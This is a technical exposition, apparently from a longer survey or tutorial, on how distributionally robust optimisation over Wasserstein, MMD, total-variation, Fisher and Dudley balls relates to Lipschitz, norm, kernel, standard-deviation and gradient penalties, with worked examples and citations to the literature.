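For $p\ge1$, the Wasserstein distance $W_p$ is the $p$-th root of the least average of (distance moved)$^p$ over all ways to transport one distribution onto another. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, give the dual of the worst-case problem for a training set $z_1,\dots,z_n$:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q h=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{z}\big[h(z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

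As in the proof of Husain's theorem, $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of distance. Without it, the training points share one limit on total movement, so how far one point can move depends on how far the others have moved. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, each point's best destination does not depend on the others, so the search over distributions becomes $n$ separate searches over data points and one search over $\lambda$. In the earlier example with losses at 0, 1 and 4, the expression $2\lambda+\max(0,2-\lambda,3-4\lambda)$ is this dual for a single training point at 0 with three possible destinations.

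The formula requires the loss to grow slowly enough that some constant $C$, point $z_0$ and exponent $q\le p$ satisfy $h(z)\le C(1+\|z-z_0\|)^q$ for all $z$. Squared error on unbounded data violates this condition for $p=1$. Moving a mass of $\varepsilon/R$ over a distance $R$ uses the whole radius $\varepsilon$ and raises the expected squared error by roughly $(\varepsilon/R)\times R^2=\varepsilon R$, which grows without bound as $R$ increases. Least-squares regression therefore needs $W_p$ with $p\ge 2$, while any loss with a finite Lipschitz constant satisfies the condition with $q=1$.

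For $p=1$, setting $\lambda$ to the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ gives the Lipschitz bound again. Moving away from $z_i$ then increases $h$ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, so each supremum is $h(z_i)$ and the expression in braces equals $\mathbb{E}_P h+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$.

The bound is exact if no dual multiplier below $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ gives a smaller value. This is guaranteed if every such multiplier makes one of the suprema infinite, which happens when the loss keeps growing in some direction at an average rate that approaches $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$. Moving mass far enough in that direction can then make the increase in loss exceed the transport penalty by any amount.

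### Linear predictors

Consider a linear classifier with weights $\beta$ and labels $y=\pm1$. Its loss on an input $x$ is $\ell(y\,\beta^\top x)$, where $y\,\beta^\top x$ is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The hinge loss of the support vector machine is $\ell(t)=\max(0,1-t)$, and the logistic loss is $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$. Theorem 1 of Gao and colleagues assumes that $\ell$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, that its slope reaches this maximum at infinity, that inputs range over the whole of $\mathbb{R}^d$, and that changing a label has infinite cost. Under these assumptions

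$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(y\,\beta^\top x)=\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell(y\,\beta^\top x)+\varepsilon L\|\beta\|_* .$$

The dual norm $\|\beta\|_*$ is the largest value of $\beta^\top x$ over inputs with $\|x\|\le1$, so it measures how much the prediction can change when the input moves one unit. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so weights $(3,4)$ give $\|\beta\|_*=\sqrt{9+16}=5$. The hinge loss has Lipschitz constant $L=1$, so at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the penalty is $0.1\times1\times5=0.5$.

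A different distance between inputs gives a different penalty. If the distance is the largest change in any coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights, here 7, and the penalty rises to 0.7. The lasso uses this penalty, which tends to set some weights to zero. It protects against errors that affect every coordinate at once.

As printed, the theorem requires the slope to tend to $L$ in both directions. The hinge loss does not satisfy this, since its slope is $-1$ below a margin of 1 and 0 above it. But the proof only requires the absolute value of the slope to approach $L$ in one direction, which holds for both the hinge and logistic losses.

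For regression with loss $\ell(\beta^\top x-y)$, the theorem also allows the target $y$ to move, with a unit change in $y$ adding as much to the transport distance as a unit change in $x$. The equality still holds, with penalty $\varepsilon L\max(\|\beta\|_*,1)$. This penalty is the same for all weights with a dual norm below 1, so robustness gives no reason to shrink them further.

### Why some mass must travel far

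Suppose the training set is the single point $x=(1,0)$ with label $+1$, and the weights are again $(3,4)$. The margin is 3 and the hinge loss is 0. The margin falls fastest in the direction $(-0.6,-0.8)$, by 5 for each unit of distance. Each row of the table moves probability mass in that direction, using the whole radius of 0.1.

| Share of mass moved | Distance moved | New margin | Loss at the new point | Expected loss |
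|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −47 | 48 | 0.48 |
| 0.001 | 100 | −497 | 498 | 0.498 |

Moving all the mass a little does not raise the expected loss, because the loss is flat until the margin falls to 1. Any mass that moves must travel 0.4 before its loss rises, and this uses less of the radius when a smaller share moves. As that share shrinks, the expected loss approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, as in the earlier example on the half-line. Kuhn and colleagues describe this pattern as usual for convex losses on unbounded data. If the training point had a margin of 1 or less, moving all the mass by 0.1 would raise the loss by the full 0.5.

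The norm penalty is therefore exact partly because the ball contains very implausible data. An input 100 units from a training point at $(1,0)$ may be unlike anything the classifier will ever receive.

### Bounded data and uncertain labels

If the inputs in this example are restricted to the unit square, as two pixel values might be, the worst input with label $+1$ is $(0,0)$, which has a loss of 1 and is at distance 1 from the training point. The worst distribution moves 10 per cent of the mass there, so the expected loss is 0.1, a fifth of the Lipschitz penalty. The dual confirms this value: at $\lambda=1$ no destination in the square has a loss greater than its distance from the training point, so the supremum is 0 and the total is 0.1. The Lipschitz constant on the square is still 5, because the loss changes at that rate near the origin.

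On a bounded data space, the equality fails at large radii unless the loss is constant. The penalty can't exceed the gap $J_P(h)$ between the maximum and the mean of the loss, whereas $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ increases. Husain's theorem assumes a compact space, so it excludes the setting in which the Lipschitz formula is exact at all radii. The equality also fails at large radii for bounded, non-constant losses on unbounded spaces, such as the ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 1.

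Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, show how to compute the exact worst case for linear models on bounded inputs. If the loss is piecewise affine, like the hinge loss, and the inputs fill a closed convex set, the min-max problem is equivalent to a finite convex programme, with extra variables for each training point that account for the limits on where its mass can go. They describe robust logistic regression on a compact set as intractable, though Luo and Mehrotra have a decomposition algorithm for it.

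Uncertain labels break the equality in the other direction, by making the worst case higher than the norm penalty implies. Let $\kappa$ be the cost of flipping a label. On unbounded inputs, the exact problem for a classifier with training margins $m_1,\dots,m_n$ is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge L\|\beta\|_*}\;\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{\ell(m_i),\;\ell(-m_i)-\kappa\lambda\}.$$

If $\kappa$ is infinite, the second term in the maximum disappears, the best $\lambda$ is $L\|\beta\|_*$, and we recover the norm penalty. In the example, flipping the label changes the margin from 3 to −3 and raises the loss from 0 to 4. At $\kappa=0.5$, a radius of 0.1 allows 20 per cent of the mass to be flipped, which gives an expected loss of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Once $\kappa$ reaches 0.8, flipping no longer increases the worst-case loss. Whether it does for other classifiers depends on their margins, so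 the penalty is no longer a function of the weights alone.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues conclude that ordinary norm regularisation implicitly assumes that every label is correct, an assumption they consider untenable in most applications. Gao and colleagues find it reasonable for many image tasks, citing the ImageNet competition as an example. A practitioner who distrusts the labels should therefore solve the larger convex programme instead of adding a norm penalty.

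### From moving training points to moving mass

The link between norm penalties and robustness is older than Wasserstein balls. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) let each of $m$ training points move by some $\delta_i$, with total distance $\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c$. They proved that the worst total hinge loss is the ordinary total plus $c\|\beta\|_*$ if no linear classifier separates the two classes.

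The proof uses non-separability to ensure that every classifier puts at least one training point on the wrong side. That point is already on the sloped part of the hinge loss, so moving it by the whole budget $c$ can add the full $c\|\beta\|_*$. No other division of the budget adds more, because moving a point by $\|\delta_i\|$ raises its loss by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|\beta\|_*$. Earlier robust classifiers set a separate limit for each point. If every point could move by $c$, the coefficient of the norm could be as large as $mc$, which Xu and colleagues consider far too cautious.

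The equality can fail without the proviso. With the point $(1,0)$, the data are separable, and moving the point by 0.1 adds no loss, although the norm penalty is 0.5. A Gaussian kernel always makes the training points separable in the feature space, so the norm is then only an upper bound on the worst loss from moved points.

A Wasserstein ball removes the proviso because it allows the mass of one training point to split. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved that, when labels are certain, the worst case over the ball is at least as high as the worst case from moving whole points. The two are equal if, for every choice of weights, some training point lies where the loss has its steepest slope. Logistic loss never meets this condition, because it only approaches its steepest slope at infinity. They also report that nobody knows an efficient method for the moved-points problem when the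 condition fails, so allowing points to split makes the problem easier to solve even though it enlarges the set of possible disturbances.

Their 2017 paper built on a 2015 result that robust training of logistic regression over a Wasserstein ball includes both ordinary and norm-regularised logistic regression as special cases. The 2017 paper extended the approach to other convex losses, regression, kernels and neural networks. Gao and colleagues then dropped the requirement that $\ell$ be convex, since the proof depends only on its slope at infinity.

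The textbook support vector machine penalises $\|\beta\|_2^2$, whereas a $W_1$ ball gives a penalty on $\|\beta\|_2$. For every radius, some weight on the squared norm gives the same classifier, and vice versa, but only the objective with the unsquared norm equals the worst-case loss.

### Convex losses, and the slack for other losses

The most general simple result in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues is that the penalty is exactly $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ whenever the loss $h$ is convex and Lipschitz in the data and the data range over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$. This holds for any norm and any reference distribution under which the expected loss is not $-\infty$. The equality is exact because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so a loss that rises steeply at one point keeps rising at least as steeply all the way to infinity.

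The survey also extends the equality from the mean to other risk measures. If the objective is conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, the penalty becomes $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)/\alpha$. For the worst 5 per cent, the penalty is 20 times as large as for the mean. According to the survey, it is unclear whether comparable formulas exist for nonlinear losses when the ambiguity set is defined by moments.

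Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, dealt with losses that are not convex. They define the slack $\Delta$ as the amount by which $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ exceeds the exact penalty, and bound it using the convex envelope $\bar h$, the largest closed convex function that never exceeds $h$:

$$0\le\Delta\le\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)-\big[\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(\bar h)-\mathbb{E}_P(h-\bar h)\big]_+ ,$$

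where $[a]_+=\max(a,0)$. The loss must be upper semicontinuous, have a finite Lipschitz constant and have a finite mean under $P$. The data space must be a full vector space, which may have infinitely many dimensions (technically, a separable Fréchet space). The cost of a move can depend on its direction. A corollary covers classifiers with certain labels by taking the envelope separately for each label.

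The bound follows from the convex case. Since $h\ge\bar h$, the worst expected loss for $h$ is at least that for $\bar h$, which is $\mathbb{E}_P\bar h+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(\bar h)$. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_P h$ shows that the exact penalty is at least the expression in square brackets. If $h$ is closed and convex, then $\bar h=h$ and the slack is zero.

For example, let $h(t)=|t|$ on the real line, with a triangular spike of height 1 added between 4.5 and 5.5. The slope reaches 3 on the side of the spike nearer 0, so $\mathrm{Lip}(h)=3$. The convex envelope is $|t|$, with Lipschitz constant 1. If $P$ is a point mass at 0, then by the theorem the penalty lies between $\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon\le5$ it is exactly $1.2\varepsilon$, because the worst case moves mass from 0 to the tip of the spike, where the loss is 6 at a distance of 5.

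The theorem is much weaker for bounded losses. On a full vector space, the convex envelope of a non-negative bounded loss is constant, so the bracket is zero and the bound on the slack equals the entire Lipschitz penalty. A further proposition shows that this bound is the best possible over all reference distributions. If $P$ puts all its mass where the loss is highest, no other distribution can have a higher expected loss, so the exact penalty is 0.

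Cranko and colleagues also connected the $W_1$ ball to adversarial attacks. Suppose an attacker can move each input within its own limit, and the limits average at most $\varepsilon$. The expected loss after the attack is then at most the worst case over the ball. The usual adversarial training objective gives every input the same limit $\varepsilon$, so $\mathbb{E}_P h+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ is also an upper bound on that objective.

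The attack with varying limits matches the ball exactly if the loss is continuous and $P$ lies on a compact set and has no atoms (single points with positive probability). The paper applies this result to training sets because a finite set is compact, but every point in a training set is an atom. The point $(1,0)$ is a counterexample because an attacker who can move it by 0.1 causes no loss, while the worst-case loss over the ball is 0.5.

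A simulation in the paper measured the combined gap between the adversarial loss and the Lipschitz-penalised loss for 100 random functions. Each function was a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels centred on 100 images of handwritten digits, with weights drawn between −2 and 2. The two losses were nearly equal for all the functions. The attacks came from a gradient-based search, which can miss the strongest attack, so the true gaps may be even smaller. But the functions were smooth and untrained, so the result may not carry over to neural networks.

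### Why the bound is loose for deep networks

The loss of a deep network is generally not convex in its input, so $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ is only an upper bound. One reason it can be loose is that the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest point anywhere, however far from the data. If the spike in the example above were at 500 instead of 5, the constant would still be 3, but the exact penalty would fall to $1.002\varepsilon$. A network can likewise be very steep in a region that contains no realistic image. Under $W_p$ with $p>1$, long moves are weighted disproportionately, so for small balls the penalty depends mainly on the gradient at the training points.

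Computing the constant is also hard. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feasible pattern of active units gives a region of the input space on which the network is linear, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm over these regions. The number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of units. Both Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues and Cranko and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Scaman and Virmaux that the exact calculation is NP-hard, even for two layers. This means no known algorithm can compute the constant for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. For Gaussian kernel classifiers, however, Cranko and colleagues found an efficient approximation by random sampling.

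For networks, the usual substitute for the Lipschitz constant is a product over layers. Let $\|W_m\|$ be the operator norm of the weight matrix in layer $m$, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two vectors, so the Lipschitz constant of the network is at most $\prod_m\|W_m\|$. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used this to show that, when labels are certain, the worst case is at most the average loss plus $\varepsilon L\prod_m\|W_m\|$.

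The product of the layer norms can be far too high because it uses the most that each layer can stretch a signal. For example, the network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ always outputs $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its first layer turns $x$ into $(x,-x)$ and has norm $\sqrt2$. Its second layer subtracts one unit from the other and also has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. This calculation leaves out the ReLU between the layers, which sets one of the two copies to zero. Ten such networks in sequence still output $x$, but the product of their norms is $2^{10}=1{,}024$. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound would add 102.4 to the loss, while the true Lipschitz constant would add 0.1.

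The product is also not convex in the weights, so for training Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues replaced it with the sum of the layer norms, multiplied by a new coefficient. They proved that for some coefficient the minimum of this simpler objective is an upper bound on the robust optimum, but the result does not specify which coefficient. In practice the user has to tune it, and it no longer corresponds to a known radius.

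## Kernel, total-variation and variance penalties

Replacing the 1-Lipschitz functions with another test class changes the distributions in the ball and the quantity that training penalises. Husain lists the gauge for several other classes: the kernel norm for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest absolute value for total variation and a root mean square for the Fisher IPM. For most of these classes, a short calculation shows when the penalty is exact.

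### The kernel norm of the loss

Staib and Jegelka derive a penalty for MMD balls from mean embeddings. Let $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ and $\|\cdot\|_k$ be the inner product and norm of the kernel's Hilbert space $\mathcal{H}$, and let $\mu_P=\mathbb{E}_P k(x,\cdot)$ be the embedding of $P$. Every $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies $f(x)=\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle$, so its expected value is also an inner product, $\mathbb{E}_P f=\langle f,\mu_P\rangle$. If the loss $h$ lies in $\mathcal{H}$, then for every $Q$ in the ball

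$$\mathbb{E}_Q h-\mathbb{E}_P h=\langle h,\mu_Q-\mu_P\rangle\le\|h\|_k\,\|\mu_Q-\mu_P\|_k\le\varepsilon\|h\|_k .$$

The worst expected loss is therefore at most $\mathbb{E}_P h+\varepsilon\|h\|_k$. This bound is the exact maximum of a relaxed problem, in which the adversary may choose any element of $\mathcal{H}$ within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_P$ and the best choice is $\mu_P+\varepsilon h/\|h\|_k$. Not every element of $\mathcal{H}$ is the embedding of a probability distribution, so the relaxed problem can have a higher maximum than the original.

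For example, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the loss $h(x)=k(0,x)=e^{-x^2/2}$ has norm 1. If $P$ is a point mass at 0, the loss is already at its maximum, so the exact penalty is 0, while the bound adds $\varepsilon$. The maximiser of the easier problem is $(1+\varepsilon)k(0,\cdot)$, the embedding of a mass of $1+\varepsilon$ at 0.

On a compact data space with a continuous kernel, the bound is exact only if the loss is a positive multiple of $\mu_Q-\mu_P$ for some $Q$ at distance $\varepsilon$. The loss is then, up to scale, the test function that best separates $Q$ from $P$. For example, the loss $h=k(1,\cdot)-k(-1,\cdot)$ meets this condition when $P$ is a point mass at $-1$, and its norm is $\sqrt{2-2e^{-2}}\approx1.315$. Moving a mass $m$ from $-1$ to $1$ gives a distance of $1.315m$ and raises the expected loss by $1.315^2m$, so the penalty equals the bound, $1.315\varepsilon$,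 until all the mass has moved.

### Constants and Gaussian kernels

The loss in the last example is sometimes negative. Adding 1 makes it non-negative without changing the exact penalty, but makes the kernel norm infinite. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2006), in *An explicit description of the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, proved that if the data space has a non-empty interior, any function in the Gaussian kernel's space that is constant on an open set is zero everywhere. The space therefore contains no non-zero constant function.

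Husain's Corollary 1 subtracts the best constant $b$ from the loss $h$, giving the penalty $\varepsilon\inf_b\|h-b\|_k$, which he presents as tighter than Staib and Jegelka's. For a Gaussian kernel on such a data space, it is never tighter when their bound is finite, because $h$ then lies in $\mathcal{H}$ and subtracting any non-zero constant takes it out of $\mathcal{H}$, so the best choice is $b=0$. The corollary does cover more losses. If $h$ is a non-zero constant plus a function $g$ in $\mathcal{H}$, subtracting that constant reduces the penalty from infinity to $\varepsilon\|g\|_k$.

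Other smooth kernels behave in the same way. Dette and Zhigljavsky (2021), in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem*, study kernels on the line that depend only on $x-y$. Such a kernel is a mixture of cosine waves whose frequencies are weighted by its spectral measure. If the moments of that measure determine it, as they do for the Gaussian and Cauchy kernels, the space contains non-zero constants only if frequency 0 has positive weight, which means that the kernel includes an added constant.

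Adding a constant $c>0$ to the kernel leaves the MMD unchanged, because $P$ and $Q$ have the same total mass and the added terms cancel. The ball is thus the same, but the space now contains every function $g+b$ with $g$ in the Gaussian space and $b$ constant. *Additive interaction modelling using I-priors* (2020) gives the norm of a constant $b$ under the kernel that always equals 1 as $|b|$. Under the constant kernel $c$ the norm is $|b|/\sqrt c$, which leads to

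$$\|g+b\|_{k+c}^2=\|g\|_k^2+b^2/c .$$

With $c=1$, the example loss plus 1 has norm $\sqrt{1.729+1}\approx1.652$, and subtracting 1 reduces this to 1.315. Husain's correction therefore tightens a finite bound for this kernel. The correction is almost unnecessary when $c$ is large. At $c=100$, the norm without subtraction is 1.319, so a user can apply Staib and Jegelka's penalty without searching for $b$.

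Many common losses remain outside the space even then. The hinge loss is zero wherever the margin exceeds 1. If the data space contains an open region of such points, the theorem of Steinwart and colleagues excludes every hinge loss that is not zero everywhere. The squared error of a linear model is a polynomial, and Dette and Zhigljavsky cite a 2010 result by Minh that the Gaussian space contains no polynomials.

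Staib and Jegelka answer that on suitable data spaces a universal kernel, such as the Gaussian, can approximate these losses arbitrarily closely. By Husain's exact theorem, if an approximation $g$ in $\mathcal{H}$ differs from $h$ by at most $\eta$ everywhere, the split $h=(h-g)+g$ gives a penalty of at most $2\eta+\varepsilon\|g\|_k$. However, $\|g\|_k$ grows without limit as $\eta$ shrinks.

### Kernel ridge regression

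Kernel methods usually penalise the norm of the model $f$, whereas the MMD penalty uses the norm of the model's loss. Kernel ridge regression, for instance, fits a function $f$ from a kernel space by minimising the mean squared error plus $\lambda\|f\|_k^2$. If the true values come from a target function $f^\star$ without noise, the loss is $(f-f^\star)^2$, which may lie outside the space that contains $f$ and $f^\star$.

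For Gaussian kernels, Staib and Jegelka solve this problem by changing the width. Write $\|\cdot\|_\sigma$ for the norm of the Gaussian kernel with width $\sigma$. They prove that

$$\|fg\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}\le\|f\|_\sigma\,\|g\|_\sigma .$$

The narrower width is natural because squaring $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$ gives $e^{-x^2/\sigma^2}$, a Gaussian of width $\sigma/\sqrt2$. That square has an infinite norm in the original space, so the change of width is necessary.

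The proof represents each function by a matrix. For $f=\sum_i a_i k_\sigma(x_i,\cdot)$, choose vectors $z_i$ whose inner products are $k_{\sqrt2\sigma}(x_i,x_j)$ and set $A=\sum_i a_i z_i z_i^\top$. Let $B$ be the corresponding matrix for $g$. The Gaussian formula then gives $\|f\|_\sigma^2=\mathrm{tr}(A^2)$, $\|g\|_\sigma^2=\mathrm{tr}(B^2)$ and $\|fg\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}^2=\mathrm{tr}(A^2B^2)$. Since $A^2$ and $B^2$ have no negative eigenvalues, the trace of their product is at most the product of their traces.

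Applying the inequality to the MMD ball for width $\sigma/\sqrt2$ bounds the penalty by

$$\varepsilon\big(\|f^2\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}+\|(f^\star)^2\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}+2\|f\|_\sigma\|f^\star\|_\sigma\big).$$

If $f$ and $f^\star$ have norms of at most $B_0$, this is at most $4B_0^2\varepsilon$. With a radius large enough to include the population with probability $1-\delta$, the population error exceeds the training error by at most

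$$\frac{8B_0^2}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2}}\right).$$

The textbook bound has an extra factor of 1/2 in front of the square root. At 95 per cent confidence, the DRO bound is about 38 per cent larger, so the derivation is useful for the new route it gives to a known result and for the penalty it suggests.

That penalty is $\|f^2\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}$. It never exceeds the usual $\|f\|_\sigma^2$ and can be much smaller. For $f=k(1,\cdot)-k(-1,\cdot)$ with $\sigma=1$, the new penalty is 1.22 and the usual one is 1.73. Staib and Jegelka used this function as the target in a simulation with normally distributed inputs, first with 1,000 training points and a noise variance of 0.01, then with 100 points and a noise variance of 1. With a well-chosen coefficient, the new penalty gave a lower population error in both settings, and it appeared less sensitive to coefficients that were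 too small.

The simulation covers a single one-dimensional target and adds noise that the theorem excludes. The new penalty also has a computational drawback, because the best $f$ is not always a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points. The usual penalty guarantees this form, which reduces the search to $n$ weights. The new penalty is still easy to compute for any given sum.

### Half the range of the loss

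Under total variation with test functions between $-1$ and $1$, the best constant to subtract is the midpoint between the highest and lowest losses. The penalty is then $\varepsilon$ times half the range of the loss. For the three-point example, this gives the $1.5\varepsilon$ found earlier.

The worst distribution moves a mass of $\varepsilon/2$ from the points of $P$ with the lowest loss to where the loss is highest in the data space. For $\varepsilon\le2$, a penalty of $\varepsilon$ times half the range of the loss is therefore exact if and only if $P$ has at least $\varepsilon/2$ of its mass at the lowest loss in the data space. For example, suppose the data space has three points with losses 1, 2 and 3, each with probability 1/3. The penalty is $\varepsilon$ up to a radius of 2/3. Beyond that, the additional mass comes from the point with loss 2, so the penalty rises half as fast until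 it levels off at 1 when the radius reaches 4/3.

Whether this ball is useful depends on the loss. If the loss is unbounded, as logistic loss is on unbounded inputs, the worst-case loss is infinite for any positive radius. With 0-1 loss, the worst-case error rate of any classifier that makes a mistake somewhere in the data space is its ordinary error rate plus $\varepsilon/2$, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, every such classifier has the same penalty, so DRO ranks them exactly as ordinary training does.

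### The Fisher IPM and the standard deviation

The Fisher IPM limits the mean square of the test functions under some distribution $\mu$, so that $\mathcal{F}=\{f:\mathbb{E}_\mu f^2\le1\}$. Mroueh and Sercu (2017), in *Fisher GAN*, introduced it with $\mu=(P+Q)/2$, which gives a symmetric version of the $\chi^2$ distance. That test class changes with $Q$, whereas Husain's theorem needs one class for the whole ball. Setting $\mu=P$ fixes the class. Mroueh, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev GAN*, calculate the distance for general $\mu$, and for $\mu=P$ it becomes

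$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(Q,P)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big(dQ/dP-1\big)^2}.$$

The expression under the root is the $\chi^2$-divergence, so a Fisher ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is a $\chi^2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon^2$. It therefore excludes any $Q$ with mass where $P$ has none.

The gauge of a loss is its root mean square. Subtracting the mean $m=\mathbb{E}_P h$ minimises it and leaves the standard deviation $s$, so the penalty is at most $\varepsilon s$. A direct calculation gives the same bound and also shows when it is exact:

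$$\mathbb{E}_Q h-m=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(dQ/dP-1)(h-m)\big]\le\varepsilon s .$$

Equality requires $dQ/dP=1+\varepsilon(h-m)/s$. The worst distribution thus changes each point's weight in proportion to how far its loss lies from the mean. Weights can't be negative, so the bound is exact as long as $\varepsilon\le s/(m-\min h)$, where the minimum is over points with positive probability.

For losses of 1, 2 and 3 with equal weights, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.816$. The lowest loss is 1 below the mean, so equality holds only up to $\varepsilon\approx0.816$.

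| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Worst weights on losses 1, 2, 3 | Worst mean | $m+\varepsilon s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.211, 0.333, 0.456 | 2.245 | 2.245 |
| 0.816 | 0, 0.333, 0.667 | 2.667 | 2.667 |
| 1 | 0, 0.211, 0.789 | 2.789 | 2.816 |
| 1.414 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 3.155 |

Beyond the limit, penalising the standard deviation can favour a model that has a higher loss on one point and no lower loss on any other. At $\varepsilon=1$, raising the lowest loss from 1 to 1.2 reduces $m+\varepsilon s$ from 2.816 to 2.803, because the standard deviation falls by more than the mean rises. The exact worst case stays at 2.789, since the worst distribution puts no weight on that point. For a large radius, a practitioner should therefore solve for the worst weights instead of adding the standard deviation.

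Staib and Jegelka also reach the standard deviation from MMD. Because searching over every distribution in the MMD ball is intractable, they restrict the adversary to new weights on the $n$ training points. Let $\vec\ell$ be the vector of training losses, $\mathbf 1$ a vector of ones and $K$ the matrix of kernel values between training points, which must be invertible. If the radius is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the exact penalty for this restricted problem is

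$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\vec\ell^{\,\top}K^{-1}\vec\ell-\frac{(\vec\ell^{\,\top}K^{-1}\mathbf 1)^2}{\mathbf 1^\top K^{-1}\mathbf 1}} .$$

This equals Husain's $\varepsilon\inf_b\|h-b\|_k$ when the data space consists only of the training points. A Gaussian kernel space on finitely many points does contain constants, so subtracting $b$ can tighten the bound.

As the kernel width shrinks to zero, $K$ approaches the identity matrix and the penalty approaches $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation. At larger widths, the penalty also depends on which points have different losses. If the training set consists of two points whose losses differ by 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 however far apart they are. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and a separation of 0.1, the MMD penalty is about $10\varepsilon$, which is close to the radius $\varepsilon$ times the slope of the loss between the points.

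Staib and Jegelka conclude that, for some kernel, the worst-case expected loss over the full MMD ball is at least the mean loss plus $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ standard deviations of the loss. The printed theorem omits the requirement that the radius $\varepsilon$ be small. Without it, the claim is false for bounded losses, because the lower bound eventually exceeds the maximum loss as $\varepsilon$ grows.

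### The Dudley metric and a comparison of the balls

The Dudley metric uses test functions whose largest absolute value and Lipschitz constant add up to at most 1. Husain's lemma on gauges gives a penalty of $\varepsilon$ times the same sum for the loss. Subtracting the best constant from the loss reduces this sum to half the loss's range plus its Lipschitz constant. For the earlier losses 0, 2 and 3 at the points 0, 1 and 4, the penalty is $(1.5+2)\varepsilon=3.5\varepsilon$. This penalty is exact up to a radius of 2/3 when all the mass starts at 0. The worst distribution sends two thirds of the moved mass to the point 1, where the loss rises most steeply, and one third to the point 4, where it is highest.

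Every Dudley test function also belongs to the test classes for $W_1$ and total variation, so the Dudley distance is never larger than either. Its ball therefore contains both of theirs at the same radius. The Dudley penalty is larger because it guards against both kinds of shift.

The table gives the distance between a dataset of 100 distinct, equally weighted records and three altered versions of it. In the last two columns, none of the altered records match any original record.

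| Distance | Double the weight of one record | Replace one record | Move every record by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 0.01 × average distance to the other records | 0.01 × distance moved | at most 0.01 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | at most 0.014 | at most 0.014 | at most 0.01 |
| Total variation, values between −1 and 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Fisher with $\mu=P$ | 0.10 | infinite | infinite |
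| Dudley | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.01 |

A Fisher ball suits a population whose groups may change in size, provided the sample already contains every kind of case that matters. The MMD and Dudley balls allow all three changes at a radius of 0.02, however far the replaced record moves. A $W_1$ ball of that radius allows one record to move at most 2 units. A radius chosen for one metric should therefore not be reused for another.

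## Small-radius approximations: gradient penalties

When the radius is small, using a $W_2$ ball approximately amounts to penalising the size of the loss's gradient at the training points, rather than its Lipschitz constant. The approximation error shrinks faster than the radius.

### Moving each point along its gradient

Suppose that each training point $z_i$ moves to $z_i+\varepsilon v_i$, where the mean squared length of the $v_i$ is at most 1. The root-mean-square distance moved is then at most $\varepsilon$, so the new dataset lies in the $W_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. If the loss $h$ is smooth, its average becomes

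$$\frac1n\sum_i h(z_i+\varepsilon v_i)=\mathbb{E}_P h+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_i\nabla h(z_i)\cdot v_i+O(\varepsilon^2),$$

where $\nabla h$ is the gradient with respect to the data, not the model's weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the middle term is at most $\varepsilon G$, where

$$G=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla h(z_i)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

is the root-mean-square gradient norm. The choice $v_i=\nabla h(z_i)/G$ attains this value, so the points on the steepest parts of the loss move furthest.

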